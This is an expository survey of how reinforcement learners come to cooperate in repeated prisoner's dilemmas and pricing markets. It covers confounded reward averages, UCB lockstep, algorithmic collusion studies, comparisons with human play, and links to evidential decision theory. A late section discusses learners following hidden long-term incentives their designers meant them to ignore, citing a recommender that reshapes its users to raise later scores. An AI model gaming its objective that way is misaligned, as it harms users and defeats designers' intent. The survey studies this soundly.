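A gradual decline in exploration has a different effect. In the version that Douglas and colleagues study, the exploration rate in round t is η^t, with η slightly below 1. They simulated 30 runs of 10,000 rounds for each combination of payoffs. Cooperation was common when R was high and P low, with a boundary at roughly

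P/R < 1/4

or γ/β < 1/4 in the paper's notation. This boundary comes from the following sequence:

1. At first both players act almost entirely at random. There is no association, so D soon has the higher average for both.
2. From then on, they play C only when they explore. With η = 0.999, each plays about 500 exploratory Cs if D stays greedy, and most of these come early. The other side matches about 125 of them, or one in four, so the average for C ends up near R/4.
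3. Exploration fades and both players defect nearly all the time. The average for D falls towards P, while the average for C no longer changes.
4. If R/4 is above P, the average for D eventually drops below the average for C, and C becomes greedy.

For instance, with R = 0.8 and P = 0.1, the average for C stays near 0.2, and the average for D falls below that after about 3,400 plays. By then the players explore in only about 2% of rounds.

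This too is confounding, and the common cause is the stage of the run. D earns more than C at every stage, but the learner played most of its Cs early, when the other side was also playing C at random, and most of its Ds later, during joint defection. Douglas and colleagues point out that early defection therefore helps produce later cooperation.

Slower decay does not prevent this. The share of matched Cs averages 1/(2(1 + η)), which approaches 1/4 as η approaches 1. Slower decay mainly reduces the role of luck. By their approximation, a game with P/R = 0.2 ends in cooperation about 80% of the time with η = 0.99 and more than 99% of the time with η = 0.999. At P/R = 0.3, the figures are about 20% and less than 1%. So longer exploration makes cooperation less likely under explore-then-commit but can make it more likely under gradual decay.

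The approximation follows only one player and assumes the other is in nearly the same position. It does not cover the case where one player returns to C much earlier than the other. The boundary is therefore a heuristic, though it agrees with the simulations. A game with R = 0.8 and P = 0.2 lies exactly on the boundary.

### Learners that never randomise

A learner can also explore without randomness. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learner adds a bonus to each average and takes the action with the higher total. The bonus is larger for actions it has tried less often. In the version that Douglas and colleagues analyse, the total for an action with n plays is

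average + √(2 ln(1/δ)) / √n

where δ is a setting between 0 and 1, and a smaller δ means more exploration. An untried action has an infinite total, so the learner tries each action at least once.

If two players use the same deterministic rule, including the same way of breaking ties, they make the same first move. They then receive the same reward, so their records stay identical and they make the same move in every later round. Because their moves always match, C always earns R and D always earns P. Once both players have tried both actions, C has the higher average from then on. Δ is 1, its largest possible value, without any phases.

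This argument works for every prisoner's dilemma and every deterministic rule that tries both actions. It works without hidden coordination because each player's record contains no evidence of what D would earn if the other player did not also change its move.

UCB learners can end up choosing the same action as each other in every round, even if they break the initial tie at random. The table shows an example with R = 0.8, P = 0.2 and δ = 1/2, in which Alice starts with C and Bob with D.

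| Round | Alice | Bob | Average for C | Average for D | Total for C | Total for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | C, then D | D, then C | 0 | 1 | 1.18 | 2.18 |
| 3 | D | D | 0 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 1.43 |
| 4 | D | D | 0 | 0.47 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| 5 | C | C | 0.40 | 0.47 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| 6 | C | C | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.21 | 1.15 |

Each player must try its other action in round 2, so after two rounds both have earned 0 from C and 1 from D. Their records are identical from then on. Rounds in which both play C raise the average for C, rounds in which both play D lower the average for D, and C has the higher average from round 6. The bonus only has to be large enough to make the players try C again. Douglas and colleagues show that δ < exp(−P²/2) is sufficient, which in this example is any δ below 0.98.

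When the two learners differ, cooperation is no longer certain. In 73,000 simulated games between UCB learners with different values of δ, 41.3% ended in cooperation. In a further 71,000 games, the learners had the same δ but one started between 1 and 99 rounds before the other. While alone, it earned 2R for C and 2P for D, like a seller with the whole market to itself. Of these games, 37.7% ended in cooperation, and the length of the head start made little difference.

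These percentages average over payoffs and settings drawn at random, so they do not give the chance of cooperation in any particular game. Apart from random tie-breaking, a game between two UCB learners has only one possible outcome. Small changes in the payoffs or in δ could reverse that outcome, and Douglas and colleagues found no simple rule for predicting it.

### How noise separates identical learners

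Identical learners stay in step only if the same moves bring them the same rewards. In a market, two sellers that charge the same price can still have different sales on a given day. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied how such noise affects UCB sellers. Each seller chose among 91 prices between 0.10 and 1.00 and saw only its own profit. Expected demand was

0.48 − 0.9 × (own price) + 0.6 × (rival's price)

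so the competitive price was 0.40 and the joint-monopoly price 0.80.

If the sellers could choose only between those two prices, they would face a prisoner's dilemma with R = 0.8 and P = 0.6 after rescaling. The high price would look better if 0.8·m_C + 0.4·m_D were above 1. This sum is 1.2 when the sellers' prices match perfectly and can't exceed 1 when they are independent. Hansen and colleagues prove that, with two prices and no noise, UCB sellers charge the same price as each other from the third round on, and the share of rounds at the low price goes to zero.

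Each simulated market with 91 prices ran for 2 million rounds, with random noise added to the profits. A signal-to-noise ratio of 10 means noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, and a ratio of 1/10 means noise of up to 10.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price, two UCB sellers | Runs with prices less than a cent apart | Median price, two ε-greedy sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.47 | 3% | 0.42 |
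| 1/2.5 | 0.48 | 7% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% | 0.41 |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% | 0.41 |

As the noise decreases, the UCB sellers' prices become higher and more alike. To check that this correlation caused the higher prices, Hansen and colleagues had one seller instantly copy the price of a UCB seller. Prices were about as high as a monopolist using the same algorithm would charge, at every level of noise.

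The sellers make the same error as the oblivious sellers of Wu and Zeevi. If the two prices always move together, the apparent effect of a price increase is −0.3 instead of −0.9, and the best price on that basis is 0.80. (Hansen and colleagues describe this as overestimating price sensitivity. The coefficient is biased upwards, but that brings it closer to zero.)

Noise undoes this because the two sellers receive different profits from the same prices. Their records diverge, they try prices at different times, and each discovers that the low price is better. To return to high prices, both would have to try one together, which becomes unlikely once their estimates differ. How much noise this takes is still unknown. Hansen and colleagues ran further simulations in which the noise grew or shrank over time, and the results suggest that the early rounds matter most.

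They also looked for this pattern in the prices of 830 products on Amazon. The top two sellers' prices were more closely correlated, and higher relative to other sellers' prices, where demand seemed steadier, judging by the flow of new reviews. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because they could not tell from the data which algorithms the sellers used. Correlations were highest for pairs in which neither seller appeared to be using an algorithm that responds to competitors' prices.

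Douglas and colleagues found similar effects in a market with 100 prices. UCB sellers charged the maximum price when there was no noise, but with noise they generally charged less than explore-then-commit sellers. Constant ε-greedy exploration led to prices near the competitive level, and decaying exploration usually led to higher prices. In a study of pretrained pricing policies, *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), UCB sellers earned about 0.29 each, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 under monopoly.

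### Learners that reach the competitive outcome

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024) prove in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* that a class of "mean-based" learners converges to the competitive outcome, or very close to it, in two standard models of price competition.

Unlike the cooperating learners, the mean-based learners of Bichler and colleagues average what each action *would have earned* in every past round, including rounds in which they chose another action. They avoid actions whose average is clearly lower. Douglas and colleagues use "mean-based" for learners that average only the rewards they actually received. In a donation game, D would have earned c more than C in every past round, whatever the other side did. Bichler and colleagues' average therefore always favours D by exactly c, and confounding can't affect it.

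A learner that sees only its own rewards cannot compute this average, but it can estimate it. Exp3, the main example, divides each reward by the probability with which it took the action. The reward from an action taken with probability 0.05 therefore counts twenty times, which makes up for the rounds in which the learner did not take that action. In the earlier example of 2,000 rounds in C phases and 2,000 in D phases, this gives estimates of −0.5 for C and 0 for D, whereas the ordinary averages favoured C.

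Bichler and colleagues also simulated learners that their theorem does not cover, using 21 prices and 250,000 rounds. On a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price), pairs of UCB learners averaged 0.78, with large differences between runs. Pairs of ε-greedy learners averaged 0.05, as did pairs using a version of Exp3 with fixed exploration. Pairs using Thompson sampling, in which a learner draws a random guess about each action's value and takes the action with the highest guess, averaged 0.

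The high value for UCB fits the other studies, since these simulations had no noise in the rewards. The low value for ε-greedy learners, here and in the simulations of Hansen and colleagues, seems to conflict with the cooperation that Banchio and Mantegazza found. One likely reason is the number of actions. With two actions, each can be the greedy choice for long periods, and its average then mostly reflects what the other side did in those periods. With 21 or 91 prices, most are rarely the greedy choice, so their averages come largely from random exploration, which compares them fairly. The starting estimates and step sizes also differ, and no simulation has varied these features one at a time.

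Mixing different learners usually brought prices down. A UCB learner averaged 0.23 when paired with an ε-greedy one, and no more than 0.04 when paired with Exp3 or Thompson sampling. In markets with ten sellers, some using UCB and the rest Exp3, prices were above the competitive level only if most sellers used UCB. Bichler and colleagues conclude that fears about collusion between such algorithms are overstated unless all sellers adopt the same susceptible one. Douglas and colleagues are more worried because sellers may well adopt the same algorithm without any agreement, by buying their software from the same supplier.

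## What changes when the learner can see or remember the last round

A learner with one estimate for each action averages rewards from cooperative and uncooperative periods together. If it sees what happened in the last round, it can keep a separate pair of estimates for each outcome of that round. In the own-past game, this removes the confounding. When two such learners meet, each can also make its cooperation depend on whether the other cooperated in the last round.

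### The own-past game with the last move in view

If the learner in the own-past game sees its previous action before it chooses, it has four estimates, two for rounds that follow a C and two for rounds that follow a D. For a myopic learner, the rewards averaged in each estimate are all the same. After a C, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1/2, while after a D, cooperating earns −1 and defecting earns −1/2. Once the learner has tried all four combinations, its estimate for D is higher by 1/2 in both cases, so it defects.

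Once the learner knows the previous action, it compares C and D with that action held fixed, as one would compare treatments among patients of the same age. The previous action was the only hidden influence on the reward, so how long the learner has spent in C phases no longer matters. With this information, all thirty Q-learners that Krueger and colleagues ran would have defected.

A learner that values later rounds has more to compare. Let V(C) be the most it can earn from now on, with discounting, if its previous action was C, and let V(D) be the same after a D. The previous action affects only the current reward, which is b higher after a C, so V(C) − V(D) = b. Playing C now costs c and makes the next round one that follows a C. The lead of C over D is therefore

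γ[V(C) − V(D)] − c = γb − c

and the learner does better to cooperate, after either previous action, exactly when γ > c/b. In the own-past game that means γ above 1/2.

| Previous action | C, γ = 0 | D, γ = 0 | C, γ = 0.6 | D, γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |
| D | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.1 |

The threshold is the one for cooperating with tit-for-tat. It also has the same form as the condition for hidden moves, Δ > c/b. The lead of C over D is

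- bΔ − c for a myopic learner that cannot see the previous action
- bγ − c for a learner that can see it

With a large enough association Δ, a myopic learner in the hidden game behaves like a patient learner in the visible game, but Δ and γ mean different things. In the visible game, playing C adds b to the next reward, and γ is the weight the learner gives to that gain. In the hidden game, bΔ is a difference in rewards that is correlated with the learner's choice of C but not caused by it.

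Patience alone does not help a Q-learner that cannot see, because it adds the same discounted term to the reward for either action.

### Rules that two learners can settle on

The last round between two learners has four possible outcomes: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the learner's own move first. A deterministic memory-one strategy assigns one move to each outcome, so there are sixteen such strategies. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked all sixteen for players who take turns learning. One player finds its best strategy while the other's stays fixed, and then they swap roles. Two players can keep the same strategy only if it is the best reply to itself after all four outcomes.

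The table gives their results for the donation game, together with a rule that comes up in the learning process below.

| Rule | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Best reply to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | always |
| Grim | C | D | D | D | if γ > c/b |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C | if γ > c/(b − c) |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | only if γ = c/b exactly |
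| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C | never |

Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift", repeats its last move after a good payoff (R or T) and changes it after a bad one (P or S). If one of two cooperating Pavlov players defects once, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The defector gains c now and loses b − c in the next round, so defecting is unprofitable if γ(b − c) > c. Grim never returns to cooperation after a defection, so it deters defection at a lower γ. With the payoffs of the own-past game, grim needs γ above 1/2, while Pavlov would need γ above 1 and so can never be stable.

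Tit-for-tat is not a best reply to itself, because playing against it is the own-past game again, where the best reply is to make the same move after every outcome. Usui and Ueda give the example of a single defection, after which two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other. Either player would do better to cooperate once and end the cycle.

These results show which rules can last, but not which one a pair of learners will reach, because always defecting is also stable.

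### From always defecting to Pavlov

Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners that start by always defecting can arrive at Pavlov. They study self-play, in which both players share a table of eight estimates, one for each action after each outcome. Their examples use the investment game with g = 1.8, γ = 0.6 and α = 0.1. With these values, defecting together forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 and cooperating together forever is worth 9. Alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth 6.5.

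The first version of the proof has no exploration. The players begin after DD, with D greedy after every outcome. The proof also requires that

- C after DD starts between 5 and 6.5
- C after CC starts between 6.5 and 9, and above the estimate for D after DD

The table follows the estimates from one start that satisfies these conditions.

| After round | D after DD | C after DD | D after CC | C after CC | Greedy rule |
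|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.80 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 7.00 | Always defect |
| 15 | 5.98 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 7.00 | Lose-shift |
| 29 | 5.98 | 7.07 | 6.99 | 7.00 | Pavlov |
| Long run | 5.98 | 7.14 | 6.99 | 9.00 | Pavlov |

1. Both players defect, and only the estimate for D after DD changes. It falls towards 5 and drops below the untouched estimate for C after DD. The players now cooperate after DD.
2. They still defect after CC, so they alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection. The estimate for D after CC falls towards 6.5 and drops below the estimate for C after CC. Now they cooperate after CC as well.
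3. They keep cooperating, and the estimate for C after CC rises towards 9.

If C after DD starts below 5, the first switch never happens. If C after CC starts below 6.5, the second switch never happens and the players keep alternating.

Like the cycles of memoryless learners, the first two steps depend on out-of-date estimates and on both players changing their moves at the same time. In step 2, the estimate for D after CC is low only because the other player always defects in the same round. A lone defection against a Pavlov player would be worth more. It would earn 3.8 in that round, followed by one round of joint defection and then a return to cooperation.

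3.8 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.36 × 9 = 8.24

This is well above the learned estimate of 6.99 but still below 9. So the players have reached cooperation with a wrong estimate of lone defection, but the correct value also favors cooperating. Bertrand and colleagues assume a γ for which this is true. The three steps above don't depend on that assumption, because identical players who never explore never defect alone. At γ = 0.1, suitable starting estimates would still lead to Pavlov, even though a lone defection would be worth 4.04 and cooperation only 4.

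Exploration lets the players learn what defection leads to. When one of them tries D after CC, it earns 3.8, but its estimate of that move also includes the discounted loss in the next round. Memoryless learners have no such correction. A Pavlov pair that is patient enough can explore and go on cooperating. This is real reciprocity, in which each player cooperates because of how the other will respond.

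The second theorem covers learners that explore. It holds if the exploration rate is small enough for Pavlov to be the best reply to itself and the step size is below a constant times

log(1/ε)/log(1/p)

where p is the permitted probability of failure. The proof limits the number of exploratory moves that are likely to occur before each switch, and it limits how far one update can shift an estimate. With small steps, a few exploratory moves cannot push the estimates off the path they would follow without exploration.

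The theorem's conclusion is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. With probability at least 1 − p, the learners reach "Pavlov or lose-shift" within a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. Two lose-shift players cooperate in only half of all rounds, and the theorem does not guarantee that the learners stay at either rule permanently.

In simulations with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds for each setting, smaller steps and less exploration made cooperation more likely. No run cooperated when the probability of the non-greedy action was 0.2, which is an exploration rate of 0.4 as defined here. Bertrand and colleagues explain this by saying that Pavlov is no longer stable at that rate. In the donation game, however, the stability condition with exploration works out as

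γ(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)b − c] > c

and with their payoffs it fails only above a rate of about 0.51. Frequent exploration may instead have kept the learners from reaching Pavlov or staying there.

They also tested a deep Q-learner, which uses a small neural network instead of a table. They couldn't set its starting estimates directly, so they first trained it to defect by having it play 500 rounds against a random opponent. It then played against itself while exploration declined, and reached Pavlov after about 6,000 training steps. It took a different route from the one in the proof, first learning to cooperate after CD and unlearning this only at the end.

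The proof's main limitation is that it assumes a shared table. It does not cover two separate learners, which can change their rules at different times. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn in which separate learners moved between several rules but played Pavlov most of the time.

### Q-learners compared with people

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) run a larger set of simulations with separate learners in *Algorithmic Cooperation* and compare the learners with people playing the same games. The payoffs are T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R = 32, 40 or 48, and γ takes four values. In the human experiments, γ is the probability that the game continues for another round. They recruited 240 participants for four of the twelve combinations of R and γ and used earlier laboratory data for the other eight.

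The Q-learners remembered one round and explored less over time. Each pair trained until neither learner had changed its rule for 100 million rounds, up to a maximum of a billion rounds. Kasberger and colleagues then measured cooperation over 1,000 further rounds and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves, with Q-learners first and people second.

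| γ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 19 | 0.4 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| 0.9 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest at γ = 0.75 and R = 40, where grim and Pavlov are both stable by Usui and Ueda's conditions. The Q-learners almost never cooperated there, so learners may not find a cooperative rule even when a stable one exists.

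More exploration increased cooperation only where cooperation was already attractive. In the table, learners would try each action after each outcome about 20 times through random exploration alone. When Kasberger and colleagues raised this to 1,000, cooperation at γ = 0.95 rose to 85% for R = 40 and 91% for R = 48, slightly above the human rates. At γ = 0.9 and R = 40, cooperation fell from 39% to about 20%.

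The two groups also cooperated in different ways. When γ was at least 0.9 and R was at least 40, between 83% and 95% of people used tit-for-tat, grim or a variant of either. Q-learners often used Pavlov or lose-shift, which people did not use. At γ = 0.95 and R = 48, 64% of the Q-learners settled on lose-shift and 10% on Pavlov. The spread of lose-shift explains why cooperation at R = 48 fell from 66% to 60% as γ rose from 0.9 to 0.95.

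Lose-shift is a poor rule because anyone who defects after DD can exploit it. Kasberger and colleagues explain its success with an argument similar to step 1 of the proof. The estimate for D after DD falls until C looks better, and if both learners switch at about the same time, they receive the higher reward for joint cooperation. When exploration then fades, the learners keep the rule. With more exploration, Pavlov became the most common rule in the games where cooperation gave high rewards.

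In the games with R = 32, 92% of the heavily exploring learners always defected, even at γ = 0.95. Kasberger and colleagues find this notable because they count Pavlov as an equilibrium there, but Pavlov is not stable at any γ below 1. A player who defects once against it gains 18 and loses only 7 in the next round. Grim is the only cooperative rule in the table above that is stable at those payoffs.

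The gap between people and Q-learners widened when the Q-learners changed partners within groups of ten. Pairing could have explained part of the original gap, because people changed partners after each repeated game while each Q-learner kept the same partner throughout training. With changing partners, the Q-learners' cooperation stayed below 10% unless γ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Lose-shift disappeared, as one would expect of a rule that depends on two learners switching together, and grim became the main cooperative rule.

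People and Q-learners respond to similar features of a game. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) simulated pairs of Q-learners that remembered one round and explored at a constant rate. Across games, their cooperation rates correlated with those of people in laboratory experiments at above 0.8. This is compatible with the lower rates Kasberger and colleagues found, because the correlation measures whether the same games bring more cooperation in both groups, regardless of the overall level.

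Schaefer also offers a reason why the stability conditions predict so little. The conditions for grim and Pavlov leave out S, the payoff for cooperating alone, so they ignore the risk of trying to cooperate with someone who defects. This risk can be large. In the games of Kasberger and colleagues at γ = 0.75, a player choosing between grim and always defecting does better with grim only if the other side plays grim with a probability above 0.27 when R = 40, or above 0.81 when R = 32. Schaefer's own measure is the ratio of the pull towards cooperation to the pull towards defection, and he finds that cooperative rules appear only once this ratio passes a critical value.

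### When the learner sees imperfectly

A signal that is sometimes wrong is an intermediate case between a visible and a hidden previous move. The 4,000-round history from the own-past game, with half the time in C phases and ε = 0.1, shows how such a signal affects the averages. If the signal misreports the previous move in 10% of rounds, the expected counts for the rounds in which it reads C are as follows.

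| Present action | Previous move really C | Previous move really D | Share really C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1,629 | 19 | 0.99 |
| D | 171 | 181 | 0.49 |

Although the signal reads C in all these rounds, Δ among them is still 0.50, just above the 1/2 that C needs to look better. The rounds in which the signal reads D give the same value. With an error rate of 5%, Δ falls to 0.33 and D looks better again. A fairly accurate signal can therefore leave enough confounding to favor cooperation. (The calculation sorts an existing history. A learner that acted on the signal might produce a different one.)

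Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, study a different kind of noise, in which players are unsure which game they are playing. They derive equations for learners that treat each observation as if it were the true state. Between updates, a learner keeps its policy fixed and collects an unlimited amount of experience. One update works like this:

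1. From the players' current policies, calculate how often each true state occurs.
2. Use Bayes' rule to find how likely each state is, given an observation.
3. Average the rewards of each action over those states and over the other players' behavior.
4. Make actions with higher average values more likely after that observation.

The modeler does the calculation in step 2. The learner itself only averages what it receives.

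Barfuss and Mann apply this to two players who face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt with equal probability in each round. In a stag hunt, each player's best reply is to match the other's action. Their paper *Non-linear dynamics of multi-agent reinforcement learning in partially observable environments* gives the payoffs.

| Game | C against C | D against C | C against D | D against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
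| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Each player gets a signal that names the game but is wrong with probability ν. Without noise, players always learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but from most starting policies they learn to cooperate in the stag hunt, which gives an average reward of 2.5 over both games. A little noise lowers this to around 2, because players sometimes get the wrong signal in the stag hunt and defect. With enough noise, cooperating after either signal becomes stable, and both players earn 5 in every round.

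The critical noise level follows from the payoffs. Suppose the other player always cooperates and the signal says "prisoner's dilemma". The signal is right with probability 1 − ν, in which case D gains 1. If it is wrong, D loses 3. Cooperation is better when

3ν > 1 − ν

or when ν is above 1/4. At ν = 0.3, for instance, C earns 5 and D earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8.

Noise does not guarantee cooperation, because defecting after both signals remains stable at every noise level, with a reward of 0. Players may also keep following their signals at noise levels somewhat above 1/4. If the other player follows its signal, D's lead after a "prisoner's dilemma" signal is (1 − 2ν)². The lead is still 0.16 at ν = 0.3, but it shrinks as noise increases, until exploration is enough to stop players from following their signals. This explains why, in a small range of noise levels, Barfuss and Mann found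 average rewards of 0, about 2 and 5 in different runs.

Cooperation in the noisy game does not come from confounding. The learner's policy is fixed while it collects experience, and its action depends only on the signal and a random draw. Among rounds with the same signal, its choice is therefore independent of the true game and the other player's move. Forcing it to defect would lower its average reward. In the own-past game, D is better by c whatever the hidden move was, so C can look better only if the learner's choice is correlated with that move. In the noisy game, one of the two possible games is a stag hunt, where C really is the better reply to a cooperator. Poor information keeps the players from treating the two games differently, and at high noise levels the mixture of the two is also a stag hunt.

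Patience makes no difference here either, because the players' moves do not affect which game comes next. The result does depend on both players being uncertain. When Barfuss and Mann gave noisy signals to only one player, that player learned to cooperate after both signals once the noise was high enough, while the other continued to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, the informed player earns about 5.5 per round and the uninformed one about 2.

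## Judging whether the cooperation is a mistake

Each time a learner cooperates in the own-past game, it gives up 1/2 of the present reward. Yet Krueger and colleagues' cooperating learners earned far more than their defecting ones. Whether cooperating was a mistake depends on how one compares C and D.

### Three comparisons

The table compares the two actions for a typical cooperating run, in which the learner plays C in about 86% of rounds.

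| Comparison | C | D | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward in the rounds where the learner took the action | −0.07 | −0.07 | neither |
| Average present reward if someone set the action in a randomly chosen round | −0.14 | 0.36 | D by 1/2 |
| Long-run reward per round from always taking the action | 0 | −1/2 | C by 1/2 |

The learner's reward estimates for C and D are equal because of confounding. If someone set the action from outside, the hidden move would be C in 86% of cases whichever action was chosen, and D would earn 1/2 more than C.

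Always cooperating still earns more than always defecting, because each C adds twice as much to the next reward as it subtracts from the current one. So comparing the effects of setting one action ranks cooperation and defection differently from comparing whole policies only because the myopic standard leaves out the next round.

The cooperating learners received about −0.07 per round, or −210 over 3,000 rounds. The defecting ones received about −0.47 per round, or −1,420 in total.

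### Cooperation as an estimation error

For a myopic learner, the right action is always D. A cooperating learner estimates that the two actions are equally good, so it misjudges the difference between them by 1/2. More data does not correct this bias, because the learner treats an average over past choices as a forecast of what its next choice will bring.

Spiegler (2023), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, models decision makers who make this error. They learn from long-run data how an action and an outcome are correlated, controlling for some other variables but possibly not the right ones. Spiegler measures their loss as the reward given up by choosing the wrong action, times the probability of choosing it. In the own-past game that would be 1/2 × 0.86, or 0.43 per round.

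Spiegler also shows that such errors can eliminate themselves. Suppose a variable x influences the outcome, the action does not, and everyone has the same preferences. The action can be correlated with x only if some people observe x and act on it. But those people can control for x, so they discover that the action has no effect and stop varying it with x. The correlation then disappears, and so does the error of people who failed to control for x. This protection can fail when two people each control for a variable the other does not.

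It also fails in the own-past game, for another reason. Spiegler assumes that anyone whose action depends on a variable also has long-run data about that variable. The learner's action depends on the phase, but it keeps no record of which phase each reward came from. The phase is just which of its estimates is currently higher, and the learner can act on this without observing it.

Judged by present reward, the cooperation is an error, but correcting it would lower the learner's reward. Cooperation loses 0.43 per round when the hidden moves are held fixed. If the learner defected whenever it was not exploring, the hidden moves would also become D, and its reward would fall from −0.07 to about −0.47. In Spiegler's basic model, an action has no such later effects, so a better causal estimate can only help.

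### Cooperation as a long-term incentive

On another reading, the ten cooperating learners failed the test of Krueger and colleagues because they followed a long-term incentive that their designers meant them to ignore. Judging by behaviour alone makes sense because, if a news recommender changes its users in ways that raise its later scores, the effect on them is the same whether the cause is planning or a biased average.

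The future benefit also helps sustain the cooperation. Most of the 0s that keep the estimate for C high are rewards the learner received only because it had cooperated one round earlier. A larger b makes cooperation more profitable in the long run and also lets C look better with a weaker association.

But the learner follows the association, which can favor one action while the incentive favors the other. With ε = 0.3, mostly cooperating still earns 0.35 more per round than mostly defecting, yet C can never have the higher average over a mixture of long phases. The reverse can happen with the two fixed-schedule players described by Douglas and colleagues. Cooperating brings them no later benefit because neither reacts to the other, yet C can have the higher average.

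Krueger and colleagues note that hiding an incentive is different from prohibiting a behaviour, "which may still occur incidentally". Setting γ to 0 did not reliably prevent cooperation in the thirty runs, but this does not show that the learner has found the long-term incentive and is pursuing it.

### Cooperation as evidential reasoning

Krueger and colleagues informally describe the correlation mechanism as reasoning that "If I'm cooperating, then I was probably cooperating on the last time-step". This resembles one side of an old philosophical dispute.

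Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, calculated from the probabilities of the various states of the world given that it takes that action. If cooperating now is evidence that the agent cooperated before, that counts in favour of cooperating, even though the present action cannot change the past one.

Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about. If the action has no influence on a state, the agent must use the same probability for that state whichever action it considers. The previous move in the own-past game is such a state, so D's expected reward is higher by 1/2 whatever probability the agent gives it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the disagreement between causal and evidential theory to the table of states and actions that both start from. Evidential theory requires the states to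 be probabilistically independent of the actions, while causal theory requires them to be causally independent.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. Evidential theory recommends taking only the opaque box, since doing so is evidence that the million is there. Causal theory recommends taking both, since the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

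The own-past game is nearly the same as Newcomb's problem. In the version by Bell and colleagues, taking one box pays 10 if the predictor filled the opaque box and 0 if it did not, while taking both pays 15 or 5. Subtracting 10 from each payoff and dividing by 10 gives 0, −1, 1/2 and −1/2, which are the rewards for C and D in the own-past game. The predictor fills the box with the probability that the agent's policy takes one box. The previous action in the own-past game is also drawn from the learner's policy, so the two problems match as long as the policy does not change between rounds.

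*Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent that faces a series of such problems, and does whatever was followed by high rewards in similar ones, ends up acting as evidential theory recommends. Oesterheld calls the proof trivial. Past rewards show how closely each choice was associated with good outcomes, which is what evidential theory uses to rank choices.

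This makes the evidential reading the closest description of what the averages contain. But it has a serious weakness as a description of good evidential reasoning, because an evidential agent should take into account everything it knows, and the learner's estimates already determine which action is greedy. Within a phase, the present action gives no information about the previous one, so an agent that knew its phase would defect. Philosophers call this kind of argument a "tickle defence", because the agent can already feel the inclination that its action would otherwise reveal.

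Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, writes that the two theories conflict whenever causal and evidential beliefs differ. For a learner that took its phase into account, these beliefs would match, and both theories would recommend D. *Egan and Agents* proposes a modified evidential theory with the same result. The agent holds fixed, as a hypothesis, a feature that is correlated with its action but not caused by it. Here the feature is the previous move, and D is better on either hypothesis about that move.

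An agent can also evaluate its policy instead of its individual actions. Suppose the learner credited each reward to the action that was greedy at the time, even when exploration made it take the other one. With ε = 0.1 and long phases, the average reward would be −0.025 when C is the greedy action and −0.475 when D is, so the learner would clearly favor cooperation. Bell and colleagues point out that in most earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems, learners assign values in this way, to whatever they choose. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the results of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies more directly.

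A policy of cooperating is consistent with causal decision theory, provided later rewards count. In the own-past game, adopting that policy causes the later hidden moves to be C, whereas the choice in a single-choice Newcomb's problem has no such causal effect.

Which decision theory describes a learner's behaviour can depend on who calculates the rewards. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) examines this possibility for agents that maximise a score from an overseer. For example, an overseer might score each action as if the hidden move were C half the time. C would then always score −1/2 and D always 0. The same averaging learner would defect, because the scores would no longer reflect the correlation.

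### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues ask which policies a learner can settle on when the environment responds to the policy itself. Their main concept is ratifiability, which has a strong and a weak form. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. It is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes have the same expected reward, even if an action it never takes has a higher one.

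If a learner in the own-past game plays C with a fixed probability p, independently in each round, C earns p − 1 on average and D earns p − 1/2. D is better at every p, so always defecting is the only strongly ratifiable policy. Always cooperating is weakly ratifiable, but only because it never plays D, so there is no second action to compare with C.

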